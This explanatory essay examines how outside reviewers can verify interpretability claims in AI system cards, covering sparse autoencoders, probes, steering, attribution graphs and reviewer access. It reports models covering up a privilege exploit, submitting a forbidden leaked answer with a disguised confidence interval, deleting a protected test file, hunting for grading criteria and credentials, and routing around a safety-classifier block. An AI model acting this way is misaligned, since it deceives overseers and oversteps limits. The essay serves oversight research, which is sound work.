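# Checking AI safety claims that rest on model internals, from outside the developer

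## What interpretability claims in safety reports say, and the tools behind them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used interpretability as safety evidence since September 2025, mainly in its system cards. A system card is the technical report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests behind the release.

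An interpretability claim is a statement about a model's safety that rests on evidence about its internal computations, not only its outputs. A reviewer is a person or body outside the developer, such as an evaluation organisation or a regulator, that checks safety claims. Anyone who can use a model can see its outputs, but usually only the developer can examine its internal computations, so interpretability claims are harder to check than ordinary test results.

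Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a search for signs that the model was strategically deceiving its testers. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internals at an early and a late stage of training, and reported that the comparison "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features". They also called the experiments "far from airtight".

Anyone with an account could put Sonnet 4.5 in a situation that rewards lying and read what it writes. That test is worthwhile, but it doesn't check Anthropic's statement, which is about a list of features, internal patterns with short labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic made the list from two versions of the model, only one of which it released, using a tool it had trained itself. The card gives the ten features that rose most on each of six sets of prompts, for a total of sixty entries with several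 repeats. One feature that Anthropic mentions is numbered 1,016,802, so the full set probably contains more than a million. Readers see only the top of each ranking and have to trust Anthropic about the rest, unless there is some way to rerun or test the tools.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, typically several thousand in a large model. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes an adjustment and adds the adjustment on. If $x_\ell$ is the list for one token as it enters layer $\ell$, then

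$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_\ell$ comes from a small network, usually called the MLP, which processes one token at a time. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the total instead of overwriting it, layer 40 can still read what layer 5 wrote, unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely.

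An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token. A 1,000-token prompt in a 60-layer model produces 60,000 of these lists in the residual stream alone.

Researchers look for directions in an activation because each number in it usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time rarely helps. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole activation, written as a list of the same length. To measure how much of a direction $d$ an activation $x$ contains, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results (the dot product, $d \cdot x$). Most of the tools assume that the model represents concepts as directions. Much evidence suggests that it often does, but a particular concept, such as an intention to deceive, may not have its own direction.

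### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A dictionary is a trained set of directions used to break activations into parts. Each direction is called a feature and usually has a label in words. The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features.

The SAE works in two steps. Its encoder gives each feature $i$ a strength, which is zero unless the activation matches the feature's pattern well enough:

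$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Its decoder then adds up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, to produce an approximate copy of the activation:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The lists $w_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ are what the SAE learns. Training pushes down the sum of two costs, the copying error and a charge for using features at all:

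$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The second term makes the network sparse. (Engineers fix the length of each $d_i$ at one, or the network could escape the charge with tiny strengths and huge directions. Some designs drop the charge and simply keep the few strongest features.)

The features an SAE finds in an activation depend on its dictionary as well as on the model. For example, an SAE whose dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly in two ways. It can use the first two directions, at strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone, at strength 5. The sparsity penalty favours the third direction because the total strength is 5 rather than 7. Without that direction in the dictionary, the same activation would come out as two features with different labels. Two competent teams can therefore get different lists of active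 features from the same model.

The copy is never perfect in practice. The part the SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, has no features or labels, so a search through the features will miss it.

Researchers label the features afterwards. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked at which texts activated a feature and which output tokens its direction promoted. Anthropic gave the label "machine-generated text" to a feature that responded to boilerplate and nonsense text and promoted the token "lorem", from the "lorem ipsum" filler that designers use. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote some of the most important ones. Researchers can grade a label with an explanation score, which measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active.

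Anthropic trained this SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through the later stage of training. It checked that copying error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions, then ranked the features by how much their average strength per token had changed between the early version and the final one. This method limits the claim about deception, because a feature that was already strong in the early version and stayed strong would not rank high. A feature that is active on only a handful of tokens in a long transcript probably wouldn't rank high either, because the average would dilute it.

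A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it imitates a computation instead of copying an activation. It takes the input of a layer's MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output, again through a few active features. Researchers can use an SAE to show that a concept is present at a layer, and a transcoder to follow how the layer turned one set of concepts into another.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception. To build one, researchers collect examples with the property and examples without it, run the model on both sets and record the activations. They then fit a single direction $w$ and a constant $b$ that separate the two sets as well as possible. For a new activation the probe gives

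$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

which is a number between 0 and 1. A cruder method skips the fitting and subtracts the average activation of one set from the average of the other.

Probes take little compute and don't need a dictionary, but they learn whatever separates the examples. If all the deceptive examples involve money and none of the honest ones do, a money detector would score as well as a deception detector. A probe also tests only for what its builders thought of in advance, whereas an SAE can reveal something nobody was looking for. Reporting that a deception probe did not fire is therefore a narrower claim than reporting that a review of the features that changed found nothing about deception, though both claims depend on the quality of the tool.

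Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations to see how behaviour changes. While the model runs, researchers replace $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where $d$ might come from an SAE or a probe. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the direction and a negative one suppresses it. SAE features and probe scores show only that a pattern goes along with something. Steering is an experiment: if the behaviour changes when the direction does, the direction has some causal role. The catch is that a hard enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a steering result means little without a null baseline, in this case the same push along random directions.

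### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. To draw it, researchers first build a replacement model, a copy of the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs in some layers. Then they run the prompt and record which features are active.

Transcoders make the influences easy to calculate. Suppose feature $i$ in an early layer is active with strength $f_i$ and adds its direction $d_i$ to the residual stream. A later feature $j$, at the same token, looks for the pattern $w_j$. If researchers freeze the attention part and the model's internal rescaling at the values they had on that prompt, the direct influence of $i$ on $j$ is

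$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

Doing this for every pair gives a very large graph, which researchers prune to the strongest links and usually simplify by grouping similar features.

The transcoders don't reproduce the layers exactly, so researchers add error nodes to the graph, each representing what the transcoders failed to reproduce at one place. An error node can have a large influence on the output, and nobody can say what the missing part means. The graph describes only the replacement model on a single prompt. Researchers need further experiments to show that the original model works the same way on that prompt, and still more to show that it does so on other prompts.

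### Natural language autoencoders

The newest of these tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), gives its results in sentences. It is a pair of language models, one turning an activation into text and one rebuilding the activation from that text. If $V$ is the first model and $R$ the second, training tries to make

$$\lVert x - R(V(x)) \rVert^2$$

small. The idea is the same as in an SAE, with a passage of text in place of the short list of active features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 credits the method to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues.

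An NLA's output is much easier to read than a list of feature numbers, and easier to read too much into. If the second model can rebuild the activation well from the text, the text must carry information about the activation, but some phrases may still be false. Training doesn't penalize a wrong detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction, and readers can't tell from the fluent text which details are wrong.

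### How the evidence entered system cards

The Sonnet 4.5 card of September 2025 was the first in which Anthropic used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out a model's actual computations. The white-box section is about 25 pages long and deals mainly with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results overstate how well it behaves otherwise. Anthropic's steering experiments suggested that this effect explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

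The section also has a method that needs no activations, logit diff amplification. It exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model by changing the scores for the next token:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{target} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{previous})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, $\alpha = -1$ gives the old one, and $\alpha = 1$ doubles the change between them. The amplified model remarked more often that it was in a test. An outsider could apply the same amplification using only output scores, if the developer supplied the full scores for both versions.

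By February 2026, the tools were no longer confined to their own section of a report. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". It also used interpretability in the chapter on the model's welfare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, has sections on unspoken evaluation awareness and on covering up wrongdoing, as well as probes for emotions. The summary of the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes an interpretability finding that the model was aware that its actions were transgressive.

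For the 5.1 models, in September 2026, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator an NLA and had it review transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most came from an early snapshot of the model, saved during training. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In one case, the model claimed to have run a simulation, and the NLA text described the claim as invented. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic concluded that none were "indicators of significant misalignment concerns".

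The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the white-box analysis as section 6.6.1, the same place as in the 5.1 card. The evidence now includes a headline measure of evaluation awareness. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal readouts tie the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

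Those figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026). In it, cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the true prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear, and that Anthropic barely estimates how that awareness changes behaviour. The scale supports the first complaint, because scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence and awareness that is present but tied to no action. Readers therefore can't tell from the published share how many of the other 57% of transcripts showed no awareness at all.

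Over these fourteen months the claims have become easier to read but, on the whole, harder to trace. In 2025 Anthropic published feature numbers, labels and a ranking. By contrast, a figure like the 43% comes from a chain of readouts, an investigator model, a judge model and a cut-off, and a mistake at any stage could change it.

Many of the recent findings also reflect badly on the developer. A reviewer has less reason to suspect Anthropic of exaggerating when it reports that its model knowingly made up a result. The reassuring conclusions drawn from such findings need more scrutiny.

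### What a reviewer has to work with

How much a reviewer can check depends first on access, which comes in three broad levels.

| Access | What the reviewer gets | Tools within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | None of the tools that read activations; tests of behaviour only |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as activations or gradients (how sensitive an output is to each internal number) | Probes and SAEs, given enough activations; steering only if the developer also lets the reviewer change activations during a run |
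| White-box | Full weights (the numbers the model learned in training), activations and architecture | All of them, given the time and computing power to train dictionaries |

Outside evaluators often work near the top of that table. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed the access and information it had for its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave it ten business days of access through the API, the interface programs use to send prompts to a model, with the model's written reasoning visible. METR also got scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. For Mythos 5.2, METR again relied on API access and some information from the company (METR, 2026).

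METR was judging how well the models could do AI research, so it may have had no use for activations. It also had much more internal information for a separate assessment of Anthropic that it finished in October, which suggests that access depends partly on negotiation.

Some reviewers have only the developers' documents to work from. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not the models themselves.

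A reviewer who wants to rerun an analysis of internals will usually find several things missing:

- The weights or activations, often of a version that the developer never released. All the activations in the NLA analysis of Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot, so even full access to the released model would not be enough to repeat it.
- The trained dictionaries and NLAs. Feature 462980 means "fake or suspicious content" only in Anthropic's own SAE. A new SAE would number its features differently and might divide up the concept differently too.
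- The examples that a probe learned from, without which nobody outside can tell what distinction it draws.
- The code behind an attribution graph, including the settings that decided which links to prune.
- The developer's failed attempts, meaning the probes that didn't work, the steering directions that did nothing and the graphs that made no sense.

The last gap, unreported failures, is the hardest to see from outside, because a card can leave them out without looking incomplete. In the section on Mythos 5.1's internals, Anthropic presented ten "interesting behaviors" and worked through two. It didn't say how many transcripts the investigator had read or how many groups of findings it had left out.

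## Splitting a claim into parts and listing what each part needs

One sentence in a system card can contain several claims that need different evidence. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a few episodes in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid that they had done so. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and Anthropic concludes that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive".

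That conclusion depends on the features picking up something real in the model, their labels being right, and an active feature amounting to awareness. Readers may also come away believing that the awareness led to the hiding and that the released model is free of both, although neither claim is in the sentence.

A reviewer should therefore start by rewriting the claim as a list of smaller ones. Most interpretability claims break down into five kinds of sub-claim:

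- Existence: some pattern in the model's activations goes along with the property in question.
- Label: the pattern means what its label says. A feature called "strategic manipulation" might respond to manipulation by the model, to text about manipulation, or to any secretive-looking computer command.
- Cause: the pattern contributes to the behaviour, so changing it would change what the model does.
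- Absence: the pattern was missing or quiet in the cases examined.
- Coverage: the cases examined include the situations in which the risk would appear.

Whether a feature is labelled correctly is a separate question from whether it affects behaviour. Steering with a mislabelled feature can still change behaviour, and a correctly labelled feature can be active without affecting anything.

Researchers often blur existence and cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims with the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association. If a direction is active whenever a model refuses a request, that is an association, and it doesn't establish that the model represents refusal there. The middle rung is intervention, in which researchers replace an activation $h$ with another value $\tilde{h}$ and compare

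$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y)$$

where $y$ is the model's output. The top rung is the counterfactual, such as which change to the activations would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where the model gave in. The paper's complaint is that researchers often describe bottom-rung evidence in the language of the higher rungs. A reviewer can catch much of this by looking at the verbs. "Accompanies" needs only readings, whereas "drives" needs an experiment.

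### Why absence is the hardest part

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an objective during behavioural tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. They consider behavioural evidence sufficient for claims about limits on bias, but think claims that a model has no deception or hidden objectives also need evidence from internals. They also think interpretability is too immature to fill the gap alone.

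One reason is that a similar problem exists inside the model. An inactive deception feature may mean that the model isn't deceiving anyone, that the dictionary has no feature for this sort of deception, or that it has one under a label nobody thought to check.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, to examine transcripts of a game in which models plainly lied. Features with the machine-written labels "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the deceptive examples. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

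The dictionary had not necessarily lost the information, though. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested deception probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B and on SAE features from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. On most datasets, the features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse, and some individual probes did better with features in a setting with pressure to cause harm. A probe can combine many features and ignore their labels. The failure in *The Secret Agenda* may therefore come more from the labels, or from watching features one at a time, than from the SAE. The two sets of experiments used different lies, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

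How much a quiet feature should reassure a reviewer depends on how often it is active when there is something to find. Suppose it is active in a share $s$ of deceptive transcripts and a share $f$ of honest ones. Finding it quiet multiplies the odds of deception by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

If $f$ is 1% and $s$ is 95%, the odds fall to about a twentieth of their previous value. If $s$ is only 20%, they fall to about four fifths, and the reviewer has learned very little. A developer that reports a quiet feature should therefore also report $s$, measured on lies similar to the ones the claim is about.

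Sampling can also miss evidence. To measure grader awareness (internal signs that a model is thinking about how its work will be scored) in a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its natural language autoencoder on 50 random tokens from each transcript. If the signs appear on a share $p$ of tokens, the sample will miss them all with probability $(1-p)^{50}$, which is about 0.5% when $p$ is 10% but 61% when $p$ is 1%. The method works when the model thinks about scoring throughout a transcript, but will usually miss it when the model does so only briefly before a decision.

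### What to ask for

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the step from evidence to claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The table lists what a reviewer needs for each kind of sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Least material that allows a check | With the report alone | What needs activations or weights |
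|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Activations on examples with and without the property, some of them chosen by the reviewer | See which layer, model version and tool the developer used, and whether a second tool agrees | Fitting a new probe or rerunning the SAE; searching other layers |
| Label | The feature's strengths on a random sample of texts as well as on its strongest examples | Compare the label with the printed examples and think of rival labels | Running new texts that would separate the rival labels |
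| Cause | Steering results for the behaviour in question, with strengths, sample sizes and a null baseline | See whether any experiment changed the pattern, and which behaviour it measured | Repeating the steering, which means changing activations during a run |
| Absence | The tool's hit rate on known cases, its false-alarm rate, its threshold and the SAE's copying error | Look for a case where the same feature was active, and for concepts nobody searched for | Running the tool on new known cases; examining what the SAE failed to rebuild |
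| Coverage | The number of transcripts, the sampling rule, the losses at each filter and the model version | Compare the situations covered with the risk, and check what each percentage is a percentage of | Running the tool on fresh transcripts from the released model |

Many of the items in the second column are ordinary records. A developer could publish hit rates, sampling rules and the number of transcripts dropped at each filter without giving anyone access to activations. The other items are harder to get while only the developer has the weights, and the next section covers ways to get them.

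### What Anthropic did with Mythos Preview

Section 4.5 of the Mythos Preview card is a good test of this procedure because it is unusually detailed. Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The activations came from a snapshot saved during post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

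Anthropic then listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task). An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to find matching features. Researchers added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

The monitoring covered transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores:

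1. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest strength in each one.
2. It flagged a transcript if that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
3. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts. Anthropic dropped groups in which the feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction.
4. It filtered the remaining groups for concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst.

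Taking a maximum keeps brief signals visible, unlike the averages used for Sonnet 4.5. But the cut-off is relative, so each feature would flag about one in a hundred transcripts even in a harmless batch, if that batch resembled the calibration set. The number of flags therefore doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves, and Anthropic presents the results as case studies.

In one case, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score and found them. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. In another, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them.

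Anthropic also examined two cover-ups from internal coding sessions. In the first, the model found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the exploit to disable itself afterwards. In the second, it came across the answer to an estimation task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer with a widened confidence interval, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

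### Testing the findings part by part

The evidence for existence is fairly good. In both cover-ups, the SAE features agreed with a second tool, the activation verbalizer, which is Anthropic's new name for its activation oracle. The verbalizer described the first model's tidying up as "cleanup to avoid detection". This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools would be, since both tools read the same model and much was visible without either. In the second cover-up, the model wrote out its plan to avoid suspicion.

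The feature labels are less reliable, as another episode shows. A safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag in a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned a version in which the user would add the flag later. Features labeled secrecy, evasion and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer's text presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

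That careful reading undercuts the summary quoted at the start of this section. The summary's third example of covering tracks appears to be this same episode, yet the summary groups it with cases of known deception. If secrecy features can be active while a model treats its action as legitimate, they alone can't show that a model knew it was deceiving anyone. For the other two cover-ups, the stronger conclusion depends heavily on what the model itself wrote and on the verbalizer, which Anthropic warns may make up details.

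Anthropic ran experiments on the causal part of the claim, though mostly on a different behaviour. It cut off real coding transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete, and let the model continue under steering. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Directions for frustration, paranoia and traits such as "perfectionist" did the reverse. Anthropic describes random-direction controls for its separate steering experiments on evaluation awareness, but none for these.

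In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Suppressing a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. The feature therefore affects the behaviour, but a reviewer can't infer that stronger activation means more danger. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing or strengthening any features in the two cover-ups, so the evidence about them is still correlational.

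Anthropic interpreted the absence of relevant features differently in two episodes. In the first, the model found the leaked answer through a database query that was too broad. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic read as "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental". In the second, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for grader awareness. It attributed this to the SAE, which may have been too small to learn the feature.

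Both readings are reasonable. In the same transcript, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This gives the first reading some support because it shows that the dictionary contained those features, but it doesn't show that the dictionary could have detected an intention to look for the answer.

The second is more troubling for anyone relying on an SAE alone. Without the verbalizer, Anthropic could have reported in good faith that its features showed no sign of grader awareness. It had the same problem two months later with Mythos 5, when the autoencoder and probes found grader awareness in training but the SAEs could not measure it. Anthropic suggested that either the features didn't exist or its method for interpreting features was inadequate.

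Coverage was incomplete, and Anthropic admits part of this. Its behavioural audits struggled to imitate long sessions on network-connected computers, where the reckless actions occurred. The feature monitoring used periodic samples. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training, which greatly improved coverage of training but not of later use.

A figure can be confusing even when the sample is well described. The Mythos Preview summary reports that the model privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. In the detailed section, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, spoken or not. Unspoken awareness was absent from 71.3% of separate conversations, but a majority of full investigation transcripts contained some. The 29% therefore seems to be the remaining 28.7% of conversations. Anthropic notes that closing "debrief"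 conversations, which discuss evaluation openly, may have raised the figure for full transcripts.

### Did the dictionary fit the model that shipped?

Nothing in the card shows that it did. Anthropic trained the SAE on one post-training snapshot and ran its analyses on "a variety of different early versions". Anthropic warns that the behaviours may not be fully representative of the final model. The methods section reports no stability check like the one Anthropic ran for Sonnet 4.5.

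A dictionary can still work after some further training, so the findings can still be useful despite the mismatch. But a stable copying error wouldn't be enough to show that the causal findings hold for the final model. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and it had difficulty tracing changes in behaviour to particular features.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the sub-claim. The conclusion about awareness concerns early versions, so those were the right ones to examine. The reassuring conclusion, that Anthropic has seen no clear cover-ups by the final model, rests on monitoring of the model's behaviour, not on interpretability, so a reviewer should not count the white-box evidence as support for it when wording the verdict.

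Later cards have the same gap. Anthropic studied grader awareness in a version that differed from the final Mythos 5 "in important ways". For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's rule was to evaluate final snapshots unless it specified otherwise, and the white-box analysis, which used an early snapshot, was an exception.

### Would emotion-based monitoring notice a cover-up?

Some of Anthropic's readings came from emotion vectors, which researchers make by contrasting activations on stories in which a character feels a particular emotion. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that can't be proved, activation of the "desperate" vector rose through the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case. Such signals sometimes came before reward hacking, so they might seem promising as a warning.

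Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests instead that the model may represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. Because people describe situations in emotional language, an emotion vector would pick up part of that representation without driving the behaviour. If so, an alarm built on these vectors would work only for dangerous situations that resemble human emotions.

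The argument draws on two findings in the card that seem to be in tension. Negative emotion vectors reduced destructive actions, yet desperation came before reward hacking. Peiris also points out that steering with either "paranoia", an emotion, or "perfectionist", a personality trait, made the model more careful. In Anthropic's earlier work on Sonnet 4.5, steering towards desperation increased reward hacking without making the model's writing look desperate.

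None of this is decisive, because different emotions could lead to different kinds of misconduct, as they do in people, and an internal state may not show in the model's writing. Peiris replies that this flexibility makes the emotional account hard to test.

Anthropic reports emotion vectors for the destructive actions and the failed tasks, but not for the two cover-ups, where it reports SAE features and verbalizer text. Readers therefore can't tell whether an emotion-based alarm would have gone off during the cover-ups, the most worrying behaviour in the card.

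Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on those two transcripts. If the vectors stay flat while the concealment features are active, the relevant information lies outside what the vectors measure. The self-disabling exploit allows a comparison within one episode, because the verbalizer's output described rising excitement while the model built the exploit but used purely strategic language while the model hid it. Two transcripts could show that an alarm based on the vectors can miss a cover-up, but not how often it would.

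Another test is geometric and needs no new runs of the model. Anthropic reports a cosine similarity of 0.13 between the "unsafe and risky code" feature and its closest emotion vectors (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Squaring 0.13 gives 0.017, so any one of those vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, although many together could account for more. Peiris asks for the same calculation for the concealment features. Anthropic could publish those numbers without releasing the vectors.

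The Mythos 5 card reports that a "feeling bored" probe unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model copied a reference solution from the project's history without telling the user. Emotion probes can evidently catch misconduct, which supports using them as alarms. But boredom is an odd name for whatever that probe detected, which fits Peiris's suspicion about the labels. Anthropic chose the example from transcripts that its probes and other sources had already flagged, so it doesn't indicate how many cases the probes missed.

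## Getting evidence from a model whose weights stay with the developer

Many of the checks in the previous section require activations, but developers rarely share their weights. A reviewer can still get evidence in five ways. The developer can hand over stored activations, run experiments that the reviewer specifies, run the reviewer's own code, load the model into sealed hardware, or let the reviewer work in its offices. Each option gives the reviewer more to work with than the one before, but requires the developer to give up more security and secrecy.

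### Does deeper access find more?

The best-known evidence comes from an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches through the data. The fourth team had only API access and didn't find it.

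The result favours deeper access, but it doesn't show which part of the access helped, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and only one team had neither. A developer could reasonably argue that the training data made the difference. If so, a reviewer should ask for the data as well as activations.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, tried to measure what each resource contributes. They varied how many layers an auditor could read, how many queries the auditor could make, and, as their measure of computing power, how large a probe the auditor could train. They trained a probe for every combination and recorded how well it performed.

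One task was detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial. Layers further from the output mattered much less, and extra queries and larger probes helped modestly. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training examples, deeper access didn't always help, but a larger probe still did. Another task was estimating how differently small classifiers treat two groups of people. For that task, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than the level of access.

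A reviewer can use this to negotiate. If a developer refuses to give access to every layer, a reviewer who is checking a lie detector could settle for activations near the output and press for more test cases. The study doesn't support the same trade for causal claims, because its auditors read activations but never changed them. Goyal and colleagues also point out that their scores are lower bounds, since a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

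### Stored activations, requested experiments and remote code

The simplest option is for the developer to record activations on an agreed set of transcripts and give the reviewer the files. This is practical for a single layer. If an activation has 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, a 1,000-token transcript takes 16 megabytes, and ten thousand such transcripts fit on a portable drive. The reviewer can then fit new probes, measure their hit and false-alarm rates, and rerun the developer's SAE if the developer shares it. But the reviewer can't steer the model or see how it responds to a new prompt.

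The reviewer has to trust that the files come from the named model and that the developer didn't leave out unfavorable transcripts. The reviewer can reduce the risk of omissions by supplying some of the transcripts, because a model computes activations for any text it reads, including text somebody else wrote. However, a model reading another author's lie may not be in the same internal state as a model producing one.

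A reviewer can investigate causal questions by asking the developer to run specific experiments. The reviewer writes down the prompts, directions, steering strengths and measure of success, and the developer returns the results. The reviewer then has to trust that the developer followed the instructions and reported every run.

Blinding can replace some of that trust. A reviewer who has derived a deception direction from stored activations can send it to the developer unlabelled, among nineteen random directions of the same length. A developer that invented an effect for one of the twenty would pick the right one only 5% of the time. The reviewer can also send the same direction twice under different names and see whether the results agree. Neither check works if the direction comes from the developer's own dictionary, because the developer would recognise it.

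Remote execution lets a reviewer run a program on the developer's machines and follow up a surprising result without delay. In one session, the program can search other layers, fit a probe and test the probe by steering the model. The developer will want to read the program first, because code that can read weights can also copy them, but reading it shows the developer what the reviewer is looking for.

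The developer will probably also limit how much data the program sends back. Activations from all 60 layers on a 1,000-token transcript come to about a gigabyte, while one probe's scores on the same transcript take a few kilobytes. A limit that hardly affects probe results could therefore stop a reviewer from exporting enough activations to train a dictionary. The reviewer still has to trust that the machine loaded the right model and returned the program's real output.

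### Is it the same model?

With any of these methods, the developer could run a different model from the one it serves to the public, even without intending to deceive. Someone might load an old snapshot or a compressed copy, and Anthropic has openly based much of its white-box evidence on snapshots that differ from the released models.

The simplest safeguard is a committed hash of the weights, which the developer publishes before the reviewer chooses any tests. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. The developer should also publish hashes of its probes, dictionaries and alarm thresholds beforehand, or it could adjust them after seeing the reviewer's cases. But a developer can publish the correct hash and run a different file, so a trusted person or system has to check which file the machine loaded.

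A reviewer without that help can compare the instrumented copy, the one that supplies the activations, with the public service. The reviewer collects replies from the public service and asks for the probabilities that the instrumented copy gives to each token in them. If the copy gives probability $p_t(v)$ to token $v$ at position $t$, and the service actually produced $y_t$, the reviewer calculates

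$$\delta_t = -\log p_t(y_t) + \sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The first term measures how improbable the token was under the copy. The second subtracts the value expected if the copy had written the reply itself. If the two models are the same, $\delta_t$ averages zero over a long sample. If $\delta_t$ typically varies by about 1, then 10,000 tokens are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.01, which is precise enough to detect many substitutions. An average of zero doesn't prove that the models are identical, because the differences between two models can occasionally cancel out.

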